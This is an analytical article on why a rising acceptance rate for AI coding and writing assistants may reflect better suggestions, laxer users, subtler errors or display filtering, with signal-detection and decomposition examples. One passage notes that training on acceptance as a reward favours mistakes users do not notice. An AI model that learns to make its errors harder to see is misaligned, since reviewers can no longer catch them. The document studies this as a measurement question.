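# Telling better suggestions from lower user standards when acceptance rates rise

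## What an acceptance rate records, and why a rise can be read in several ways

AI assistants for programming and writing suggest code or text while a person works. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. It can rise because the suggestions have improved, but it can rise by the same amount because users check less or ask for less, or because the assistant's errors have become harder to see. Companies that build or buy these assistants use the rate as a sign of how useful the suggestions are, and they tend to conclude from a rise that the assistant has improved.

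### What counts as accepting

A suggestion is code or text that an assistant offers and a user can take or leave. An acceptance is the recorded action of taking it, and that action differs a good deal between products.

The most familiar form is inline code completion. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, sends the code around the cursor to a language model and displays the model's continuation in the editor. The programmer presses Tab to insert it or declines it by continuing to type. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues counted these events for 2,047 developers over four weeks in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022). The average developer reached about 13,100 points at which Copilot's rules allowed for a completion, saw about 1,870 completions and accepted about 500, or 27% of those shown.

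Text suggestions work in much the same way. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that completes sentences as people write email in Gmail. Some research tools let writers accept a suggestion in smaller pieces. In the experiment behind *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), a suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer accepted it word by word. Other assistants offer a whole draft, and accepting one means less because the user may only then start working on the text. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which users acted as editors and finished faster with whole-email suggestions, but had a greater sense of agency and produced more original content with sentence suggestions.

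With coding agents, which plan a task and edit several files on their own, there is often no step in the editor where the user accepts a change. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* gives a sample record in which Copilot's agent added 2,342 lines and the count of acceptances stayed at zero. The human decision then comes later, when a colleague reviews the pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared codebase. The acceptance rate of pull requests usually means the share that are merged. A company can also divide approving reviews by all reviews, and the two figures can differ because one pull request may receive several reviews. Some products do have users accept or reject changes during the session. Anthropic, for instance, reports a "suggestion accept rate" for its agent Claude Code, the percentage of times that users accept its edits to files.

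The acceptance rate also depends on how acceptances and suggestions are counted. For code in a chat window, GitHub counts clicking the Copy button as an acceptance, but not pressing Ctrl+C. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing letters of gratitude with an autocomplete tool, divides acceptances by acceptances plus rejections, which leaves out suggestions the writer neither accepted nor rejected. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (2025) found that developers at the business-data company accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines.

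None of these logs shows whether the user read or understood the suggestion. A Tab press after half a second counts the same as one after two minutes of careful reading. An acceptance also doesn't mean that the user kept the material. Anthropic's total of accepted lines, for example, doesn't subtract lines that were later deleted. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for the average developer, 46% of accepted completions were unchanged after ten minutes, and 76% were unchanged or only modestly edited. About a quarter had therefore been deleted or substantially changed within ten minutes, but they still counted towards the acceptance rate.

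### How the rate became the standard measure

People relied on acceptance rates despite these gaps because the alternatives were worse, or at least slower. A developer of a completion model can test it before release by deleting a piece of existing code and asking the model to restore it, but many different continuations would be acceptable, and there is no simple way to grade them automatically. Laboratory scores also don't fully carry over to real work. Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier Microsoft tool whose top five suggestions contained the correct method call 90% of the time in offline tests and 70% of the time in use. Acceptance data comes from real users doing real tasks, and the software already records it.

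Buyers had their own reasons for using acceptance rate. In LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article for engineering managers, Sabrina Farmer, chief technology officer of GitLab, says it is the only measure that lets a company compare competing assistants like for like, and Yonatan Arbel of the software firm JFrog calls it easy to instrument. Both have doubts about it, but Laura Tacho, of the developer-analytics company DX, goes further. She advises against using it as a key signal of productivity now that nobody needs to establish whether the tools work at all.

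GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. It therefore added other targets, such as the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. Yet GitHub still shows the acceptance rate on its customer dashboard, and tells administrators that a rising rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". But users can come to trust suggestions more without the suggestions becoming more useful, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

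### What Ziegler and colleagues found

The best-known evidence in favour of acceptance rate as a measure is a study by Ziegler and colleagues, all at GitHub. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score of perceived productivity and tested which usage measure correlated with it most closely.

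Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the score, at 0.24. Persistence, the share of accepted completions that remained in the code, was the obvious alternative, but its correlation was only 0.06 for completions unchanged after thirty seconds and zero for those unchanged after ten minutes. Measures that divide surviving completions by all completions shown reached 0.17 to 0.23, but these include the acceptance rate as a factor. The result surprised the researchers, whose explanation is that a suggestion a programmer can use as a template to tinker with may help more than a correct line that saves only a few keystrokes.

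That explanation is plausible, but the finding supports less than its frequent use implies. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score. More importantly, the score measures perceived productivity, not quality. Only one of the twelve statements concerned how good the resulting code was, and it recorded the programmer's own opinion; nobody inspected the code. A person who likes the tool may accept its suggestions readily and also rate it well in a survey, and this alone would produce a correlation even if that person's suggestions were no better than anyone else's. Ziegler and colleagues note that a developer who accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, because of a faulty Tab key, will probably not be extra productive. They also point out that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in turn would probably raise the rate without helping anyone.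 They recommend acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and for comparing small changes to a model, but not as the sole criterion.

The study also found that the acceptance rate varied while Copilot ran on a single fixed model throughout the four weeks. Among users in the United States, the rate was 21.2% in working hours, 23% in the evenings and at night, and 23.5% at weekends. When the researchers modelled the pattern, the hour itself mattered very little. The rate depended mainly on who was coding and whether the time was usual for that person, and people accepted less when they worked outside their habitual hours. An acceptance rate can therefore change by two points with no change in the model, and an obvious explanation, such as people relaxing their standards at the weekend, may be wrong.

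### The Copilot series

*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) found a larger rise the following year in the records of 934,533 Copilot users. Dohmke was then GitHub's chief executive, and his co-authors came from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Keystone.AI. According to ITPro's *GitHub*, a news report on the paper, developers accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months of use and 32.1% in the next three, with the rate approaching 34% in the sixth month. Copilot has changed several times since, so the figures are dated, but they remain a good example of the problem because the dataset is large and the rise has so many possible explanations.

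Dohmke and colleagues used acceptance rate as their indicator of productivity, so they interpreted the rise as a growing productivity benefit. They attributed it to developers getting past the learning curve and becoming more comfortable with the tool, to product improvements, and to trust that grew with use. In a footnote, they mention ongoing research into possible overreliance.

User learning is a reasonable guess at why acceptance rates rise. A programmer who discovers that a clear comment or a well-named function draws a better completion will get better suggestions from the same model, and will be right to accept more of them. There is direct evidence that product improvements can also raise the rate. GitHub (2023) described how its engineers began to include similar text from other files open in the user's editor, and one of them called the result "a huge lift in our acceptance rate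 and characters retained". The gain in characters retained is some evidence that the suggestions improved, since a change that merely made users careless would not obviously lead them to keep more of what they accepted.

Less checking would produce the same curve. People who have seen a tool succeed a few hundred times may stop reading its output closely. Dohmke and colleagues appeal to comfort and trust, which describe this as well as they describe skill. Pressure from managers can have a similar effect. LeadDev reports that some managers set targets for AI use, and developers may then accept suggestions to keep the figures high.

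An acceptance rate can rise because dissatisfied users leave, even if nobody who stays changes their behavior. Suppose half of a tool's users accept 44% of suggestions, the other half accept 14%, and everyone sees the same number of suggestions. The average acceptance rate is 29%. If half of the users with the lower rate stop using the tool, the average among those who remain is 34%.

Dohmke and colleagues provide some evidence that departures do not explain the whole rise. In an appendix, they find that developers accept more suggestions as the days since they started increase, holding constant the number shown. They report that the result holds with individual fixed effects, which in effect compare each developer with the same developer earlier on. People who leave cannot create a rise within the records of people who stay. But the technique cannot separate the remaining explanations, because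 each extra day of a developer's experience is also a day later in the life of the product. Learning, model quality and inattention all increase together, and the regression gives them a single coefficient.

In the same paper, the fifth of developers with the least prior activity on GitHub accepted 31.9% of suggestions, and the most active fifth accepted 26.2%. Dohmke and colleagues take this to show that less experienced developers benefit more. They may be right, but we would expect the same gap if experienced programmers noticed more faults, or if they worked on harder problems where the suggestions were worse. Three years later, *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) still described the difference between accepted and rejected suggestions as "not yet well understood".

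### Scrutiny and standard

"Users have become less careful" can describe two different changes, less scrutiny or a lower standard. Scrutiny is how closely a user examines a suggestion before accepting it, and the user's standard is how good a suggestion must seem to be accepted. A programmer who reads every line of a clumsy function and accepts it anyway, because she intends to rewrite half of it, has high scrutiny and a low standard. A colleague who wants only flawless code but glances at each suggestion for a second has a high standard and low scrutiny, so he will accept whatever looks flawless at a glance.

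Studies of writers offer examples of both low scrutiny and lower standards. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), participants gave written reasons for accepting or rejecting an assistant's suggestions about a research text. The most common reason for accepting a suggested interpretation was vague endorsement with no specific rationale (15 cases, against 7 for the next category), while people who rejected the interpretation mostly named a logical flaw in it. Low scrutiny would produce vague reasons like these, though they do not prove that anyone failed to read the suggestion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a lower standard. Many of its participants treated suggestions as template text they could modify later, which "appeared to lower their threshold for acceptance", and would accept text they agreed with only tangentially. Some also accepted suggestions because the prose was well formed.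 In those cases the effects of scrutiny and standards are hard to separate, because good prose can satisfy a standard and also discourage a closer look.

Lower scrutiny raises the acceptance rate only when a closer look would have given the user a reason to refuse. A hurried user may dismiss a good suggestion as easily as accept a bad one, and *MindCopilot* (2026) observes that writers reject some suggestions almost instantly for obvious violations and examine others with more care. Lower standards can also be sensible, for example when a rough draft is easy to fix, and checking an assistant less may be reasonable if it has become more reliable. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), matching suggestions to the writer's own style increased the use of suggested text by about five percentage points, and writers with AI assistance revised less while taking in more of its text. Better-fitting suggestions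 would explain these results, but so would lower standards among the writers.

The reason for a rise matters because companies already base decisions on the acceptance rate. Suppose an assistant's rate goes from 30% to 35% after an update. If the suggestions improved, the company has grounds to release the new model to everyone and might assign fewer people to review the code. If users lowered their standards instead, the rise is no evidence that the new model is better, and the company would be cutting review just as more errors were reaching the reviewers. Developers can also use acceptance as the reward when training a model, as the makers of the code editor Cursor have done. The reward then rises whether the suggestions improve or users become less careful, and each round of training favours whatever people accept, including mistakes they do not notice.

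## Why the acceptance rate alone cannot decide

Users accept some good suggestions and some bad ones, and the acceptance rate counts both without distinguishing them. Suppose a company defines a good suggestion as, for example, one that does what the programmer intended and needs no correction. Three quantities then determine the acceptance rate: the share of shown suggestions that are good (π), the fraction of good suggestions that users accept (the correct-acceptance rate, H), and the fraction of bad suggestions that users accept (the false-acceptance rate, F).

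Good suggestions make up a fraction π of everything shown and users accept H of them, which contributes πH to the rate. Bad suggestions make up the remaining 1 − π and users accept F of them, which contributes (1 − π)F. Therefore:

acceptance rate = πH + (1 − π)F

### Three ways to go from 30% to 35%

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 400 are good (π = 0.40). Users accept 240 of the good suggestions (H = 0.60) and 60 of the 600 bad ones (F = 0.10). They accept 300 in total, a rate of 30%, and one in five of the accepted suggestions is bad.

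After an update, the acceptance rate is 35%. In Case A, the suggestions have improved, raising π to 0.50, while users treat good and bad suggestions as before. In Case B, the suggestions are no better, but users have lowered their standard and accept more of both good and bad suggestions, so H rises to 0.67 and F to 0.137. In Case C, the users and the share of good suggestions are unchanged, but the assistant's errors look more plausible, so only F rises, to 0.183.

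| | π | H | F | Acceptance rate | Bad share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30% | 20% |
| Case A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 35% | 14.3% |
| Case B | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.137 | 35% | 23.5% |
| Case C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.183 | 35% | 31.4% |

The dashboard shows 35% in all three cases, yet more than twice as many errors enter the codebase in Case C as in Case A (110 per 1,000 suggestions shown, against 50). Other combinations would also give 35%, because one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Within limits, we can choose any two and solve for the third. The suggestions could even have become worse. If π fell to 0.35 while H rose to 0.70 and F to 0.16, the acceptance rate would still be 35%.

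Experiments with known right answers can separate acceptance of correct answers from acceptance of wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 difficult questions, of which the AI model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of assistance clearly raised people's accuracy on the 46 and made no meaningful difference on the 76. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A single figure for how often people followed the model would have combined the help and the harm. For a coding assistant, nobody has the right answers in advance, so estimating π, H and F requires experts to grade a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions without knowing which model or period they are judging.

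### Sensitivity and criterion

H and F can both rise because users have become more willing to accept suggestions, and F can rise because users find it harder to recognise bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people detect faint signals in noise, measures users' willingness to accept separately from their ability to tell good suggestions from bad. It assumes that each suggestion gives the user an impression of its quality, which is a point on a single scale, and that the user accepts anything above a cutoff. Good suggestions tend to make a better impression than bad ones, but the two groups overlap. In the standard version, the impressions in each group are normally distributed, with the same spread in both.

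The theory then gives two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression of a good suggestion and that of a bad one. A user with a d′ of zero cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive for a cautious user and negative for one inclined to accept.

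At the start of the example, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and c is 0.51. Case A changes neither. In Case B, d′ stays at 1.53 and c drops to 0.33, so users distinguish good from bad as well as before but accept suggestions more readily. In Case C, d′ falls to 1.16.

The criterion c also drops to 0.33 in Case C, although these users have not moved their cutoff. The bad suggestions now look better to them, which moves the halfway point closer to the cutoff. A lower c is therefore evidence of a lower standard only if d′ has not changed.

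*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two formulas to how people take advice from AI systems. It reanalyses more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, and looks at the cases in which the person's own judgment differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so H was 0.34 and F was 0.20. These averages imply a d′ of only about 0.43. The figures do not transfer directly to code completion, because they leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed. But they suggest that people can turn down a lot of advice without being good at spotting the bad advice. There was also no clear overall increase in sensitivity across 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answer.

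Case B is the simplest form of lower standards, and real users who relax will often change in more complicated ways. Someone who reads less gets a noisier impression of every suggestion, which lowers d′. Suppose that hurried reading makes the spread of impressions 1.5 times as wide and the cutoff doesn't move. H falls to about 0.57, because some good suggestions now look poor at a glance, and F doubles to about 0.20. The acceptance rate rises to just over 34%, and about 34% of what users accept is bad. This is worse than any of the three cases, and it results from inattention alone. A hurried user may also move the cutoff in either direction, so c can change too.

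A fall in d′ could therefore mean that errors have become subtler or that users are looking less closely. A fall in c at constant d′ is also ambiguous. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) cites research in which people's acceptance depended on how confident the AI claimed to be, and recommends that advice be persuasive as well as accurate. If an update gave every suggestion a more confident comment or a neater layout, good and bad suggestions might both look better by the same amount. H and F would then rise together as in Case B, even though no user had lowered their standards. Even a company that knew π, H and F exactly would have to show its users the same suggestions at both times to find out whether the users had changed.

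### Splitting a mixed change

An update may improve the suggestions while users also become more lenient. Demographers and economists have a standard method for dividing up such changes, the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. It splits the difference between two averages into a part that comes from the mix of cases and a part that comes from different rates within each kind of case. Here the mix is the share of good suggestions, and the rates are H and F:

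change in acceptance = (change in π) × (H̄ − F̄) + π̄ × (change in H) + (1 − π̄) × (change in F)

A bar marks the average of the values before and after. The first term is the quality part, and the other two together are the user part.

Suppose π rises from 0.40 to 0.45 while users relax their standards a little, so that H goes from 0.60 to 0.635 and F from 0.10 to 0.117. The acceptance rate again rises from 30% to 35%. The quality part is 0.05 × 0.509, about 2.5 percentage points, and the user part is also about 2.5 points. Using the starting or final values instead of the averages would change the split slightly.

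The arithmetic is exact, but the names of the parts are misleading. In Case C, all five points are counted in the user part, although the users are the same people behaving in the same way and only the errors have changed. The user part covers any change in how often users accept suggestions of a given quality, whatever the cause. The quality part measures how many suggestions are good, but not how harmful the bad ones are.

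### When a lower standard is rational

A user who never adjusted to a better assistant would be making a mistake. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the usual formula for the best cutoff, which in the terms used here is:

β = [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of accepting a bad suggestion / cost of rejecting a good one)

β is the likelihood ratio at which accepting becomes worthwhile, meaning how many times more common an impression must be among good suggestions than among bad ones. The fraction in square brackets is the odds that a suggestion is bad. As π rises, those odds fall, which lowers β and makes the cutoff that minimises expected loss more lenient.

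In the equal-spread model, the natural logarithm of β equals d′ × c, so the users at the start of the example have a β of about 2.2. The odds of a bad suggestion are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. Dividing β by these odds gives about 1.5, so the users' cutoff is best for people who lose about 1.5 times as much by accepting a bad suggestion as by rejecting a good one. If π rises to 0.50 while the costs and d′ stay the same, the best β drops to about 1.5 and the best c drops from 0.51 to 0.25. If users adjust fully, H becomes about 0.70 and F about 0.15, and the acceptance rate rises to 43%, instead of the 35% in Case A.

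These users accept a larger fraction of the bad suggestions they see, but they have not become less careful. A suggestion that only just passes their cutoff has a 59% chance of being good, as it did before the update. They can accept it on a weaker impression because they have better reason to trust its source. The share of accepted suggestions that are bad falls from 20% to 18%. The decomposition would still assign more than half of the rise in the acceptance rate to the user part, even though none of it would have happened without the better suggestions.

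There is good evidence that people shift their judgments in this direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer, and they missed 51.1% of them when only 10% of the images showed cancer. A user who checks suggestions for errors is in a similar position once errors become uncommon.

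Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the images that needed labels, but varied their share among the practice images on which workers received feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous. The images they had recently seen thus changed their judgment, even though the real frequency stayed the same. By the same mechanism, users of an assistant that has become excellent at routine code might become more lenient about its database queries, even if those have not improved.

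A better assistant also makes checking less worthwhile. If half of all suggestions are bad, a careful reader finds an error in every second one, but if 5% are bad, only in every twentieth. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this trade-off for a recruiter who sees an AI's assessment of a job candidate. The recruiter can follow the AI or investigate, at a cost C, to learn the truth, and a correct decision is worth 1. Investigating is worthwhile only while the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, for example, the recruiter investigates when that chance is between 20% and 80% and otherwise follows the AI. A more precise AI pushes more cases outside that range, so the recruiter investigates fewer of them, and the two together can make more mistakes than they did with a less precise AI. The model assumes that investigation always reveals the truth,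 which favors the human, but Dell'Acqua argues that the tension would remain under a more realistic assumption.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 applicants. Some worked with an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others with one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, were more likely to follow the recommendation automatically, and judged the applicants less accurately, even though they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

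Less effort does not always do such damage. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment, run in 2024, in which showing people an assessment by GPT-4o, then a leading model, reduced their effort by 9% to 11%. Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, and the lost effort did little harm to the quality of people's own information. Participants followed the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves, so a more lenient criterion would have been an improvement for them.

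A rise in acceptance is worthwhile only if the effort saved outweighs the harm from the additional errors accepted. In Case B, users accept 28 more good suggestions per 1,000 shown and 22 more bad ones. Leaving reading time aside, the change is worthwhile if the harm from an accepted error is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a good suggestion. Counting the time saved on reading would raise this limit somewhat. An error that the compiler catches at once probably falls below the limit, but a security hole in a payment system does not.

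The answer can also differ between the user and the employer. A programmer who skips a check saves time, but a colleague or customer may run into the bug. An employer can pay for more vigilance, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the necessary pay rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers spend nearly all their effort on output that is already correct. Past some point, a company may reasonably decide to tolerate the errors. It should do so deliberately, but a rising acceptance rate gives it no reason to think it has a decision to make.

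### Outcomes exist only for accepted suggestions

A company cannot settle the matter just by tracking how often accepted code fails, because rejected suggestions never run and nobody learns whether they would have worked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, points out the same problem in hiring, where an employer finds out how well a candidate performs only after hiring them.

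Knowing exactly which accepted suggestions were good would still not show whether the suggestions had improved or users had lowered their standards. Suppose the company at the start of the example has this information. It then knows that πH is 0.24 and (1 − π)F is 0.06. These are two equations with three unknowns, so π could be anywhere from 0.24, if users accept every good suggestion, to 0.94, if they accept every bad one. The outcomes in Case C would be ambiguous in the same way. An assistant with a π of 0.30, whose users accept 80% of good suggestions and 15.7% of bad ones, would produce the same 24% and 11% as the assistant in Case C, whose π is 0.40.

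The company cannot safely fill the gap by assuming that rejected suggestions resemble accepted ones of the same length or in the same programming language, because many of the reasons users reject suggestions, such as a plan to restructure the file next week, are not logged.

### The average can improve while the standard falls

Outcomes for accepted suggestions do at least show the bad share, which fell in Case A and rose in Cases B and C. But a falling bad share does not rule out a lower standard, because the bad share is an average over everything users accept, while the standard determines the weakest suggestion they will still accept.

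Suppose that at the start the 300 accepted suggestions each had an 80% chance of being good, so 240 were good and 60 were bad. Users refused another 50 that each had a 50% chance of being good. After the update, each of the 300 has a 90% chance of being good, but users have become lax and accept the other 50 as well. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 35%, and the bad share of accepted suggestions falls from 20% to 16%, because 30 of the 300 and 25 of the 50 are bad. Both figures have improved, even though users now accept suggestions that they would rightly have refused a month earlier.

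The same dilution occurs in Case B, though it is milder. The share of bad suggestions among those accepted rises only from 20% to 23.5%, even though 22 of the 50 additional acceptances (44%) are bad. An auditor who samples accepted suggestions at random will mostly draw ones that users would have accepted under the old standard too.

Researchers on discrimination have studied this problem, which they call infra-marginality, for decades. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, by which a bank is probably demanding more of minority applicants if they repay their loans more often than white applicants do. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the test as one of the most popular methods in the field. But a group's repayment rate averages over borrowers with different levels of risk, so it can differ between groups that face the same standard, as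 *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains. A company that compares the quality of accepted suggestions before and after an update is running an outcome test on two periods instead of two groups, so its comparison has the same weakness.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) show how badly averages can mislead in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. In their model, police officers search a driver when the chance of finding contraband exceeds a threshold. They construct two situations with identical statistics: officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In one situation, red drivers face the lower threshold (30%, against 35% for blue drivers). In the other, blue drivers do (25%, against 30% for red drivers). The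 only other difference is how risk is distributed within each group, which nobody observes.

Real data can have the same structure. Simoiu and colleagues analysed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. In Raleigh, police searched black drivers more often than white drivers (4% against 2%) and also found contraband on them more often (16% against 13%). By the outcome test, this would mean that officers held white drivers to the harsher standard. But the researchers estimated that officers searched black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, and white drivers only when it was at least 9%. They concede that nobody can be certain which analysis better describes the officers' decisions, but they give several reasons to prefer their own, including a similar result for Hispanic drivers, for whom all the tests lead to the same conclusion.

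Simoiu and colleagues had too few observations to estimate the thresholds without further assumptions, a problem much like the one that acceptance rates create. Each combination of a racial group and a police department has three unknowns, the threshold and two numbers that describe the distribution of risk, but only two observed rates. The researchers assumed that the distributions had a particular mathematical form and that each combined one effect for the group with one for the department. With these restrictions, the observations outnumber the unknowns once there are at least three groups and five departments.

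A company could try the same method with periods in place of racial groups and teams in place of departments, using the acceptance rate and the share of accepted suggestions that turn out well. But a before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because with only two periods the unknowns outnumber the observations no matter how many teams the company includes. The estimated standard would then depend on the analyst's further assumptions.

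## Correcting for changes in what is shown, to whom, and how it is counted

An acceptance rate can rise even if users haven't lowered their standards and the model writes the same code as before. The assistant may show fewer suggestions, people who accept a lot may make up more of its users, or the company may have changed what it counts. These causes are the easiest to correct for, because the company controls the display and the counting rules and already logs who uses the assistant. The company should correct for them before asking whether users have lowered their standards.

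### Fewer suggestions and a higher rate

A coding assistant doesn't have to display everything its model produces. Cursor's completion feature, Tab, runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could predict what the user will do next. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jacob Jackson, Phillip Kravtsov and Shomil Jain of Cursor explain how they used reinforcement learning to train the model to suggest nothing in such cases. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that actions with higher rewards become more likely.

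In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward displays a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection would set the threshold at any other value t. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

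The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the two models had about the same number of opportunities to suggest something, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

The change may still have helped users by interrupting them less. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, users rejected 70 of every 100 suggestions. In the same time, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would reject about 49. But a reader who saw only the 28% rise in acceptance rate would probably imagine a much larger gain in useful code.

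A filter can produce the whole rise in the running example. Suppose the company hides 160 of the 1,000 suggestions, and users would have accepted only 6 of them. Users then accept 294 of the remaining 840, or 35%.

The filter's effect on π, H and F depends on which suggestions it hides. If all 160 are bad, π rises from 0.40 to 0.48, and the suggestions shown are better on average, although the model writes the same code as before. But a filter can also work by hiding suggestions when the user is busy and would ignore almost anything. Suppose it hides 64 good suggestions and 96 bad ones, and users would have accepted 5 of the good ones and 1 of the bad ones. Then π stays at 0.40, H rises to 0.70 and F rises to 0.117. Anyone who looked only at H and F would conclude that users had lowered their standard, but both rose because the company stopped showing suggestions to users when they were busy.

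The timing of suggestions can have a large effect on acceptance rates. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), users accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared without a delay, 15.4% after a fixed delay and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their behaviour. The three phases ran one after another, so other changes may have contributed to the differences.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, provide further evidence that acceptance depends on what the user is doing. They used data from 21 programmers who had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, such as thinking or checking documentation. A model that predicted acceptance from the usual logs was right 61.9% of the time, which rose to 83.6% with the labels.

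### What hiding likely rejections does to the rate

The same paper gives a reason to hide suggestions that has nothing to do with improving a statistic. Checking a suggestion takes time, and the time is wasted if the user rejects it. Under the paper's assumptions, an assistant should hide a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is below:

P* = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

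If checking takes 5 seconds, there is no wait and accepting saves 20 seconds of work, the threshold is 25%.

These times are hard to estimate, so Mozannar and colleagues relied on the predicted chance of acceptance. They had two weeks of records from 535 Microsoft programmers writing Python with the August 2022 version of Copilot. They trained a model on part of the data and tested which suggestions it would have hidden in the rest, where users had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. A cautious setting would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9%, of which users had rejected 91.3%.

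The paper calculates that the aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, and says this is probably an overestimate. The published formula mistakenly subtracts 4.6% of the acceptances instead of 4.6 acceptances per 100 suggestions shown. Users accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. The filter would hide 52.9, including 4.6 that users accepted, which leaves 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions, or 38%.

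With the corrected figures, the acceptance rate still rises by more than 15 points, but users accept about a fifth fewer suggestions. The cautious setting would raise the rate to about 28% and lose 6% of the acceptances. Both estimates assume that users would have treated the remaining suggestions as they did before, which old records cannot confirm.

Live experiments gave similar results. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised tests at JetBrains, which makes programming software. One group of users had a filter that hid unpromising completions and another did not. The filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of written code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, but these falls were not statistically significant in groups of 62 to 151 people.

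A larger test, with about 3,500 Kotlin users, added a second model to decide whether to request a completion. The acceptance rate rose significantly, by 2.7%, but the share of completed code fell significantly, by 2.4%. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would have concluded that the assistant was contributing more, when it was contributing slightly less.

### Counting per opportunity

One correction is to divide acceptances by opportunities, the moments when the assistant could have made a suggestion, whether or not it displayed one. The average developer in the study by Ziegler and colleagues had an acceptance rate of 27%, but only 3.8% when counted per opportunity. In the running example, if each of the 1,000 original suggestions counts as an opportunity, the filter raises the acceptance rate to 35% but lowers acceptance per opportunity from 30% to 29.4%.

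Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report enough data to make this correction. Users of their assistant initially accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions (18.4%). The researchers then added a filter that used signs such as typing speed and recent acceptances to block 768 of the next 2,190 requests. Users accepted 486 of the 1,422 suggestions from the remaining requests (34.2%). As a share of all requests, including blocked ones, acceptances rose only from 18.4% to 22.2%.

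The remaining rise of nearly four points is harder to explain, because a filter can only remove suggestions. Users may have become more receptive once the assistant interrupted them less, grown used to the assistant, or moved on to different work. The study had only nine regular users and did not assign the filter at random, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

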